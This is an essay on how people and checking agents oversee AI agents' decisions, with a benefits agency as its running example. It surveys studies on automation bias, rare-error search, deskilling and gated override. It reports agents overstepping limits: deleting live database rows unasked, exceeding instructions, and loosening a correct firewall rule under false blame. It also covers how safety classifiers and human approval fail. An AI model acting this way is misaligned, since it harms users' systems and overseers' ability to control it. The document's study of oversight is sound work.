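However, a wrong suggestion cut the caseworkers' accuracy by two thirds on the easiest questions. The caseworkers also rejected much correct advice. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right answered only 65 per cent correctly, compared with 22 per cent for those working alone.

When the chatbot was wrong, the caseworkers would often have done better without it, so their higher average with it doesn't mean they would be good at catching its errors. The agency's agents are right 95 per cent of the time, so a reviewer who approves everything is also right 95 per cent of the time but catches none of their errors.

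### Sources and stated doubt

Links to sources did more than explanations to protect people from wrong answers in an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In it, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictitious AI assistant. The figures show how often they gave the same answer as the assistant:

| What the assistant provided | When it was right | When it was wrong |
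|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People often agreed with the assistant more when it was wrong, because the researchers chose questions on which the wrong answer was tempting. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, but adding an explanation removed most of that protection.

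People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70 per cent of responses, compared with 83 per cent when the explanation was consistent). A system that removes every inconsistency before a case reaches the reviewer therefore takes away a useful warning.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link to a source. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but didn't open them. Some of this difference may be because more careful people open more links. Even so, an agency would do better to show the payslip next to the decision than to put it behind a link.

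In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions alone and then revise their answers after seeing an AI system's answer and the medical literature it cited. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

Many of those 23 losses came when a citation seemed to support the system's wrong answer. When a doctor was right and the system was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 cases if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged which citations were supportive, so the study doesn't prove that the citations changed their minds.

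The payslip shows how a genuine citation can support a wrong decision. The figure of €2,880 is on the page, but if the screen highlighted it and cropped out its label, the reviewer would see evidence that appears to confirm the agent's mistake. A citation has to include enough of the document to show what the number means.

Kim and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which a language model's answers included statements of uncertainty or had their uncertain parts highlighted on screen. Some of these versions helped people rely on the model when it was right and not when it was wrong, but others did not.

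The reviewer probably needs to know which part of the decision is in doubt. Even if the 97 per cent were well calibrated, a single figure for the whole refusal would not show them where to look. A note that the payslip contains two amounts that could be monthly earnings would lead them to the error.

### Watching the steps

A reviewer could follow everything the agents did instead of reading a summary. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. The standard display listed the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. Participants found it long and repetitive, and they missed small errors with large effects. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Six times it could not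 find the price of a youth ticket and used an estimate, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three shorter displays of finished tasks. People recognised 39 per cent of the wrong results as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent when they saw a text that cited screenshots, and 65 per cent when they saw a display that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong results often said it was because the agent's process looked sensible.

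A flowchart of the mistaken refusal would look sensible too, because the agents read the payslip, applied the limit and checked the result. A list of assumptions would have to include "€2,880 is the claimant's pay for one month", which a reviewer could test.

The researchers then built a display around requirements and assumptions. In the third study, people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A benefits agency that tested a similar display by timing its reviewers, or by asking whether they liked it, could easily mistake faster or more pleasant review for better review.

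### How developers check agents

Software developers were among the first professionals to supervise AI agents every day. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) identifies four forms of oversight work, based on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025.

Before handing over a task, developers set limits on the agent, for example by listing files it was never allowed to delete (*a priori* control). They also agreed on a plan with the agent and broke large tasks into small ones that they could test separately (co-planning). While the agent worked, they could watch its log and interrupt it (real-time monitoring), but they rarely did. In the interviews, they talked most about checking the finished code (post hoc review).

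A benefits agency could also act before the final review, for example by requiring its intake agent to stop whenever a payslip contains more than one total. This would have prevented the wrong refusal without relying on a reviewer to notice it.

The developers often found the agents' code too long to read in full, so they relied on substitutes. Some judged the work by the plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Others took passed tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the agent's summaries, or trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well. One developer sent the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. But another read and approved every line of code for serious projects.

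Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of work, not as laziness. That is fair to the developers, but necessary shortcuts can still be unreliable. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents abandoned an average of 28 per cent of the steps in their plans, so a plan is a poor record of what the agent did. Departing from the plan isn't necessarily a mistake, since developers were no more likely to change the code later when an agent had done so.

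Passed tests are useful evidence only if the tests could have caught the error. The wrong refusal would pass the obvious ones, since every field is complete, the amount is a valid number and the agents applied the correct limit. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar problem in an experiment with 36 people who supervised a programming agent. They were often highly confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence of a defect.

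The interviews cover a narrow group. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most participants were at well-resourced technology firms. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they seldom watched the agents work. The study can't show how common each shortcut is, or whether benefits staff use the same ones. But a reviewer with 86 seconds per claim has at least as much reason to rely on a tidy summary.

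### A record that people can follow

When several agents handle a case, a reviewer may be able to read each agent's log but not follow the decision as a whole. Reid and colleagues call this oversight illegibility. Each agent holds only part of the reasoning, so no single log contains all of it. In the payslip case, the intake agent's log reads "monthly earnings: 2,880", the assessment agent's reads "earnings above limit" and the checking agent's reads "comparison confirmed". A reviewer can understand every line but has to trace the figure back to the payslip to find the error.

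Tracing a harm to the decisive step can fail because the logs have gaps, or because they are complete but so long that nobody finds the step. Sometimes no step is decisive because several individually reasonable actions caused the harm together. Mitchell and colleagues add that the relevant details are scattered across components that may change or disappear. An agency therefore has to save the record when the agents make the decision, because it can't expect to reconstruct it when a claimant complains six months later.

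Handing over facts in fixed fields wouldn't have prevented this error, because the field for monthly earnings wasn't empty. The record also has to show where each fact came from. Reid and colleagues recommend marking which shared material the agents generated and which has been verified, and logging what each agent inferred as well as what it received. For the claimant's earnings, the entry could look like this:

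| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | €2,880 |
| Recorded as | Monthly earnings |
| Source | June payslip, page 1, lower box |
| Label on the page | "Total for year to date" |
| Other amounts on the page | €480, "Gross pay this month" |
| Entered by | Intake agent |
| Used by | Assessment agent, checking agent, final agent |
| Compared with the original by | Nobody |

The error is now easy to see, because the label on the page doesn't match the name of the field. But if the intake agent writes this entry itself, it may also miscopy the label. The entry should therefore appear beside an image of the page, and ordinary software should record which agent entered the figure and which used it.

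A claim may contain dozens of such facts, too many to check in 15 minutes. The screen could first list the facts that would reverse the decision if they were wrong. This refusal depends on a single amount, so the reviewer could check that amount and still have most of the 15 minutes left for the rest of the file.

Reid and colleagues also propose a readable label for each handoff, recording which agent passed what task to which other agent, why, and with what context. Software can combine these labels into a map of how information moved through the system. A map of the wrong refusal would show three agents depending on the €2,880 but only one line leading back to the payslip, so the reviewer could see at once that the later agents had added no independent evidence.

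To test whether such a record works, Reid and colleagues suggest regularly giving reviewers a sample of finished cases and asking them to reconstruct what happened, what evidence the agents used and where someone could have stepped in. The agency would measure how accurate the reconstructions are, how long they take, which handoffs the reviewers miss and how confident they feel. For the payslip claim, a reviewer should be able to identify the intake agent's entry as the error and point to the €480 on the page. If trained staff need 40 minutes to do this, the agency can't expect them to manage it in a 15-minute review.

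## Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer can have the payslip on the screen, look at both €480 and €2,880, and still confirm the refusal. Such a miss can have four causes: automation bias, attention that fades during a long session, the tendency to overlook things that seldom occur, and the gradual loss of the skill needed to judge the software when it does most of the work. The cause matters because a break may restore a reviewer's attention but won't bring back a lost skill.

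### Bainbridge's ironies

These problems appeared in factories and aircraft long before they appeared in offices. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operators with the remaining tasks. Most of those tasks involve watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

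People are bad at monitoring displays where little happens. Bainbridge cites experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on such a display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the person monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

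An institution installs a computer because it decides faster or better than the operator, and then asks the operator to make sure that it decides correctly. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task". The operator can't repeat the computer's work at the same speed and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the operator's judgement was too poor to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to check the computer's.

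That argument is too pessimistic for benefit claims, at least where the dispute is about a fact. A chemical plant keeps changing while the operator thinks, but a payslip showing €480 stays the same however long the reviewer takes to check it. The argument applies better to questions such as whether a claimant had good cause to resign, where the reviewer can only compare their own judgement with the agents'.

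### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has measured how well people check an AI agent's actions one by one. Its programming agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked users for permission before it ran commands. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, checks the commands instead and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares the two methods.

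A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that they were under evaluation but not which behaviour the study was about. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran if they did.)

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, stopped the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped six that the classifier let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943. The remaining 110 commands got past both.

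Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17 per cent of the time. Those who had already answered 50 or more requests stopped it about 5 per cent of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester met only one such command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. Fatigue also explains only part of the failure, because even fresh testers missed the command about five times in six. They had probably learned within minutes to expect harmless requests.

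Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because flagged sessions are not typical.

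The experiment also has limits. The testers worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had nothing to lose by clicking "approve". A developer whose own database was at risk might check more carefully, although real users approve 97 per cent of requests. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it published the results in an announcement that made auto mode the default for many customers. Yet in the same announcement it advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. It adds that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

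The experiment therefore shows that people check badly when they answer a stream of nearly identical requests, not that careful review is useless. The benefits agency's reviewers spend 15 minutes on a file, whereas the testers glanced at a line of code. But if the agency had them read all 1,000 claims at 86 seconds each, every reviewer would finish their fiftieth claim in 72 minutes. If their catch rate on the selected claims fell to 13.6 per cent, they would correct fewer than 3 errors a day instead of 12.

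People don't always notice when they stop checking. Some of those interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* had deliberately checked less when the stakes were low or time was short, which can be sensible. Others realised only afterwards that they had been approving actions and asking for repairs without thinking about the content. A log of approvals and repair requests is therefore weak evidence that anyone was reviewing.

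### Wrong answers from a trusted system

Automation bias can affect even alert reviewers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes it to people overlooking signs of an error or considering the system's judgement better than their own. The report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also made fewer corrections.

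In the best-known experiment on specialists, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a standard category for how suspicious it looked. An AI system supposedly suggested the category. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

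| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, since correct suggestions presumably raised the left-hand figures. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI system was also simulated, so the results can't be applied directly to a product in clinical use.

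In a study from July 2026, ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme read mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to Taib, Partridge and colleagues in *Automation bias in action*. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results for 60 cases, many of them chosen because the tool had got them wrong. Where the tool had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent alone to 39 per cent with the tool.

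But where the tool had marked a healthy spot as suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of cases, up from 21 per cent before. Readers inspect the places that are marked, and can take the absence of a mark as a sign that there is nothing to inspect. An agency that highlights doubtful fields in a claim should expect its reviewers to pay less attention to the other fields.

Eye-tracking cameras recorded that, for cancers the tool missed, the readers' gaze settled on slightly fewer points per second with the tool (0.44) than without it (0.47). Such a small difference can hardly explain why the detection rate nearly halved. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and judged it harmless because the tool had not marked it.

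People trained in the weaknesses of AI can still miss its errors. In a Pakistani trial in the summer of 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six invented patients after completing a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's answers, and the researchers had planted errors in three of the six answers available to half of the doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9 per cent for doctors given sound answers and 73.3 per cent for those given the flawed set. About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have prevented some mistakes.

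Other research found little or no bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The other four all tested specialists on tasks like their own work. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, when AI falsely marked healthy brain scans, the share that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 per cent. The share for very experienced readers stayed at 63 per cent. But each group made only 30 such readings, and the mammography results show that specialists doing familiar work can still err badly.

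The agency should probably expect its caseworkers to resist wrong answers better than online workers do, and to accept them most often on the questions they know least about. The EDPS concludes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the institution should treat the system as if it were deciding alone and design its oversight accordingly.

### Errors that hardly ever occur

Reviewers can also miss errors because errors are rare. Psychologists study this with visual search tasks, in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when 50 per cent of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did.

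Rarity is a different problem from fading attention. In classic attention experiments, the signal appears only briefly, so people miss it if their minds wander. A suitcase image or a benefit claim stays on the screen until the person viewing it moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, yet people still miss the rare target.

When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they call something a target, and they may give up the search sooner. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professionals did not reliably differ from novices. Small studies tended to find the largest shifts, which suggests that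 journals favoured striking results and that the true effect is smaller than the combined estimate, though still likely to be large.

A simple model shows what a higher threshold does. Suppose every claim gives a reviewer some feeling of suspicion. The feeling varies from claim to claim in a bell curve, and wrong decisions on average arouse two standard deviations more of it than correct ones. The reviewer changes every decision above some threshold. If the agency's reviewers read all 1,000 claims, two thresholds would give these results:

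| Threshold for changing a decision | Errors corrected, out of 50 | Correct decisions spoiled, out of 950 | Wrong decisions sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the two averages | 42 | 151 | 159 |
| At the average for wrong decisions | 25 | 22 | 47 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both rows. The higher threshold more than halves the number of correct decisions the reviewer spoils, but it also lets 25 original errors pass. Reluctance to change a decision is therefore partly rational when errors are rare. The lower threshold would be better only if missing an error did more than about seven and a half times as much damage as spoiling a correct decision.

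A reviewer who has the documents can check a suspicion before acting on it. They should open the payslip on a slight doubt but change the decision only with proof. The rarity of errors does most harm when it stops reviewers from checking. After finding nothing wrong in 40 payslips, a reviewer may not open the next one.

Adding reviewers may not help if the rarity of errors affects them all in the same way. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51 per cent of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote of seven students missed more.

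If each person spots an error with probability *p*, a majority of three spots it with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1−*p*). This is better than one person when *p* is 0.6 (65 per cent) but worse when *p* is 0.4 (35 per cent). An agency that wants several people to check a claim should therefore investigate the claim whenever any one of them objects, and accept the extra false alarms.

A good selection rule already reduces the problem, since each of the agency's reviewers then meets about five errors a day.

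### Skills that fade

Checking a decision takes the same knowledge as making one, and people keep that knowledge by using it. Bainbridge argued that operators who only watch a process lose their fine control of it and remember less of how it behaves. They then have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, because people gain this knowledge by trying things and seeing the results.

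The decline can stay hidden for years. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time were relying on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. The benefits agency is in the same position if its four reviewers all decided claims for years before the agency started using agents, since reviewers who join later may never have decided a claim alone.

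The most-discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 endoscopists performed without AI before and after their centres introduced it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards.

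If AI caused that drop, doctors lost about a fifth of their detection rate. But the study included only nineteen doctors, and it was observational, as Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Nobody assigned some centres to adopt AI and others to wait, so a change in patients or workload could also have lowered the rate.

Later findings are mixed. The September 2026 review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* contrasts this study with a prospective trial in which doctors neither gained nor lost skill. An editorial on work by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes signs that doctors learn from the tool over time. Such learning is plausible when the tool points at a growth the doctor can then see. A benefits reviewer who reads only "refused, earnings above limit" has much less to learn from. Skill loss is the least certain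 of the four causes, but an agency would be slow to notice it because the people who could detect it are the ones losing the skill.

### Remedies and their costs

Reviewers may be less likely to copy the system's answer if they write down their own before seeing it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, partly because it leaves a record of what the reviewer thought. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this order in an identification task with members of the public and cadets from West Point, the US military academy. The public switched to wrong advice in 9 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. These rates are low, but everyone answered first, so the study can't show how much the order contributed. Both groups ignored correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice, which is a drawback of independent judgment. The doctors in the dermatology study also answered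 first, but they still gave up 23 right answers.

Hiding the model's answer from reviewers may matter most in low-confidence cases, which institutions are most likely to send to people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a model answered with low confidence, 76 of them incorrectly. People who saw the model's answers adopted the wrong ones more than half the time.

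Deciding a whole claim unaided takes longer than checking the agents' decision, so the agency would review fewer claims. It could instead ask the reviewer to find only the fact that decides the claim. In the payslip case, the reviewer would type in the claimant's June earnings from the document before seeing the agents' figure, which would take less than a minute. Ordinary software would then compare €480 with €2,880 and flag the difference.

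Forced delays have a weaker record. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that neither of these worked. Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which a delay did reduce the bias. The results may differ because people missed the targets for different reasons. A delay can stop someone from pressing "nothing there" out of habit, but it can't make anyone read. A 30-second pause on each of 24 claims a day would take 12 minutes of a reviewer's time, and the reviewer might not use that time to read the claims.

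Only one of the seven methods worked. It inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people learned immediately whether they were right, but it also produced more false alarms. Epping and colleagues tested a similar idea with 290 users of a medical labelling app. One image in five showed a cancerous cell, and users got immediate feedback on a third of the images. When cancerous cells were as common in the feedback images as in the rest, individuals missed roughly 35 to 40 per cent of the cancerous cells. When half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

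The same researchers got a better result by asking nine people for a probability instead of a yes or no, averaging their estimates, and correcting them using the images with known answers. Misses fell to about 9 per cent, compared with 28 per cent when nine people voted yes or no, and false alarms stayed near 3 per cent. But with nine people per claim, the agency could review only about ten claims a day.

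Planting errors also makes errors less rare. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, planted cases improved detection no more than having two people screen each image. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it and do all the work themselves. The agency could avoid that by telling its reviewers that some errors are planted, though not which ones.

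A warning about a particular answer can help as well. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 doctors trained in using AI saw diagnoses from ChatGPT, half of them deliberately wrong. One group also saw how accurate the system usually was, and a traffic-light signal for each case based on ratings by three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the confidence interval is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9. Since the doctors got both kinds of information together, the trial can't separate their effects. The signal also helps only if the other models detect the mistake, and a green light on a wrong diagnosis could make doctors more likely to accept it.

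The most promising change to how agents ask for permission is probably to have them ask less often and about bigger decisions. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for a whole task, and users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of single permission requests. The difference suggests that people engage more with a question that is worth their time. It also fits the model in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, in which reviewers tire.

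But the two percentages measure how often users say no, not how often they catch errors. A user may reject a safe plan because they want a different design, and most single commands deserve approval. A 3 per cent rejection rate would be excellent if 3 per cent of the commands were dangerous and users rejected exactly those. To find out whether people catch more errors in plans than in commands, researchers would have to plant errors in plans and count how many are caught, as Anthropic did with commands.

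In the benefits agency, a more consequential approval might cover a group of claims. When the factory closes, a reviewer could spend an hour deciding how the agents should interpret its severance agreement, then approve or correct their interpretation for all 200 workers. This uses the reviewer's attention well, but a mistake by the reviewer would affect all 200 workers.

There is good reason to rotate reviewers and give them breaks, but little measurement of how well either works. Mitchell and colleagues propose both, along with shared shifts for high-stakes work, but their paper argues for these measures without testing them. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment suggests that shorter sessions would help, but it doesn't show how long a break is needed to restore attention. Rotation can also lead to a loss of knowledge. Bainbridge noted that plant operators came in 15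 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Benefit claims are largely separate from one another, so swapping reviewers should lose less knowledge there. Users may resist these interruptions, since early evidence suggests that they dislike the designs that make them rely less on AI.

To counter skill loss, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. The agency could similarly have reviewers decide some claims alone, with the agents' result hidden until afterwards. If each reviewer spent one of their six hours on this, the team would catch about two fewer errors a day among the selected claims. Whether practice would preserve reviewers' skills is uncertain, because the colonoscopy studies measured a possible loss of skill but did not test whether practice prevents it. The agency would still benefit immediately,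 because whenever the reviewer and the agents reached different results, a colleague could check the file and find out which result was wrong.

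## When AI agents review other agents' decisions

Even if breaks and practice keep reviewers sharp, the invented agency's four reviewers can read at most 96 of its 1,000 daily claims. A checking agent can read all of them without tiring. In Anthropic's test, the classifier also stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did.

Suppose the agency adds a checking agent that flags 80 per cent of the wrong decisions and 3 per cent of the correct ones, and every flagged claim goes to a reviewer. On an average day the agent would flag 40 of the 50 errors and 28 or 29 correct decisions. The reviewers would get about 69 claims, more than half of them wrongly decided, compared with 21 per cent under the confidence threshold. If they still corrected 60 per cent of the errors they saw, they would fix 24 a day instead of 12 and still have time for 27 more reviews.

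That is a strong case for automated checking, and some research supports it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that groups of agents with a verification step contain errors better than agents that work independently. But the 80 per cent figure is an assumption, and how well checking works also depends heavily on what the checking agent is allowed to do when it disagrees.

### Advising, blocking and replacing

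A checking agent has the least authority when it only advises. The audit agent in Allianz's food-spoilage scheme has no formal power over the payment but a good deal of influence, because the employee who decides learns about the case from its summary. Allianz reports that the whole scheme has cut the processing time for claims under 500 Australian dollars from about seven days to less than one.

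A checking agent can also advise the deciding agent, which may then redo its work. This is riskier because language models tend to give in to criticism. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines how agents damage correct work after false accusations. In one of its tasks, someone wrongly blames a firewall rule that is blocking traffic correctly, and the researchers record whether the agent loosens it. In the benefits agency, an unfounded objection could turn a correct award into a refusal if the assessment agent treated every objection as an instruction.

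A checking agent that can block decisions holds a decision until a person has looked at it. Such an agent can catch most errors simply by rejecting nearly everything. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) reports an extreme case in which two checkers rejected every correct example in one test and still let a few wrong ones through. A rule that blocked everything would have done better and cost nothing to run. If the agency's checking agent objected to 10 per cent of correct decisions instead of 3, it would raise 95 false alarms a day. With the 40 real errors, the reviewers would get 135 claims, 39 more than they can read, and claimants with blocked awards would wait for their money.

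The strongest authority a reviewing agent can have is to replace another agent's decision with its own. This saves the most staff time because no person has to look at the claim. For the same reason, the result is still legally a solely automated decision, however many agents have approved it.

### An experiment on overruling

A checking agent's skill is separate from its authority, because the same recommendation can help or harm depending on when it takes effect. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) tested this by keeping the recommendations the same and changing only the authority.

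In the experiment, one agent is given seven options and must pick the best one that a binding rule allows. In the "spatial" task, the options are policies at different points on a map, and seven imaginary people each have a preferred point. The rule protects one of these people by excluding policies too far from that person's point. The best permitted policy is the one with the smallest total distance to all seven people's points, weighted by how much each person cares.

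The agent's proposal is always in one of three states:

- **Correct** (C): it is the best permitted option.
- **Violation** (V): it breaks the binding rule.
- **Improvable** (U): it obeys the rule, but a better permitted option exists. In a benefits agency, this could be a lawful repayment plan that is harder on the claimant than another lawful plan.

A second agent then reviews the proposal and recommends an option. Under broad override, its recommendation takes effect whenever software can read the response. Under the "evidence gate", it does so only if the reviewing agent supplies figures proving that the proposal breaks the binding rule and that the replacement obeys it. Ordinary software checks these figures against the task data. Ali applied both arrangements to the same responses, so any difference in the results comes only from how much authority the reviewing agent has.

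For each state *s*, *δ_s* is the share of final decisions that are optimal under the gate minus the share under broad override. If *π_s* is the share of proposals in that state, the overall effect is

*Δ = Σ π_s δ_s = π_C δ_C + π_V δ_V + π_U δ_U*

A positive *Δ* favours the gate. By design, the gate never changes a correct proposal, so *δ_C* can't be negative, and it never improves an improvable one, so *δ_U* can't be positive. The experiment was needed to measure the size of the effects.

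Ali used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small 24B, and 96 tasks per state. A second set of tasks required choosing a portfolio of public projects that stays within a budget, covers enough of a protected group and brings the greatest benefit. The table gives *δ_s* in percentage points.

| Task and model | Correct | Violation | Improvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
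| Spatial, Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolio, Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolio, Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

With broad authority, each model replaced 85 of the 96 correct spatial proposals with worse ones. The gate prevented all of this damage with very little loss of benefit. In the portfolio task the loss was large, because both models were good at improving portfolios that already obeyed the rules, and the gate blocked every such improvement.

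The better arrangement therefore depends on what the first agent usually produces. With Mistral's portfolio figures, if 95 per cent of proposals are correct, 3 per cent are violations and 2 per cent are improvable, *Δ* is about +37 points (0.95 × 40.6 + 0.03 × 0 − 0.02 × 87.5). If the shares are 40, 10 and 50 per cent, it is about −28 points. The benefits agency's agents are right 95 per cent of the time, so it has far more correct decisions to protect than lawful ones that could be improved.

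Ali also ran the spatial tasks with proposals the models wrote themselves, instead of ones he had planted. Compared with no review, Qwen's broad review corrected two decisions and spoiled seven, while its gated review corrected one and spoiled none. Mistral's broad review corrected six and spoiled four.

Perhaps the models changed so much because the form always called for a recommendation. In a follow-up with 48 tasks per state, they could explicitly retain, replace or escalate the proposal. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept 19 of the 48 violations and every improvable proposal. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals, three of them with options that broke the binding rule. Neither model escalated any cases, so an agency can't assume that a checking agent will call for a person just because its instructions allow it.

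The percentages don't apply to a benefits agency. Both models are small and far weaker than the best current models, the tasks were synthetic with a computable right answer, and no human reviewers took part. The models also reviewed proposals without documents to read, whereas most errors in casework start with documents.

The gate could also keep a wrong decision in place if its software tested recommendations only against the agency's record. In the payslip case, the intake agent recorded monthly earnings of €2,880 where the payslip showed €480. If a checking agent read the payslip and recommended an award, the software would find that the recorded €2,880 exceeds the €600 limit and that the refusal breaks no rule, so the refusal would stand. To avoid this, the agency would have to accept an amount and its label on the original page as proof, and test the proof against that page.

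### Two checkers with the same blind spot

The agency might add a second checking agent to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 20 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. Of the day's 50 errors, 2 would get past both. If their misses are correlated, the share that both miss is

*p² + r·p·(1−p)*

where *p* is the miss rate of each checker and *r* is the correlation, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.08, or 12 per cent, and 6 errors remain. At a correlation of 1, the second checker is useless and 10 remain, as with a single checker.

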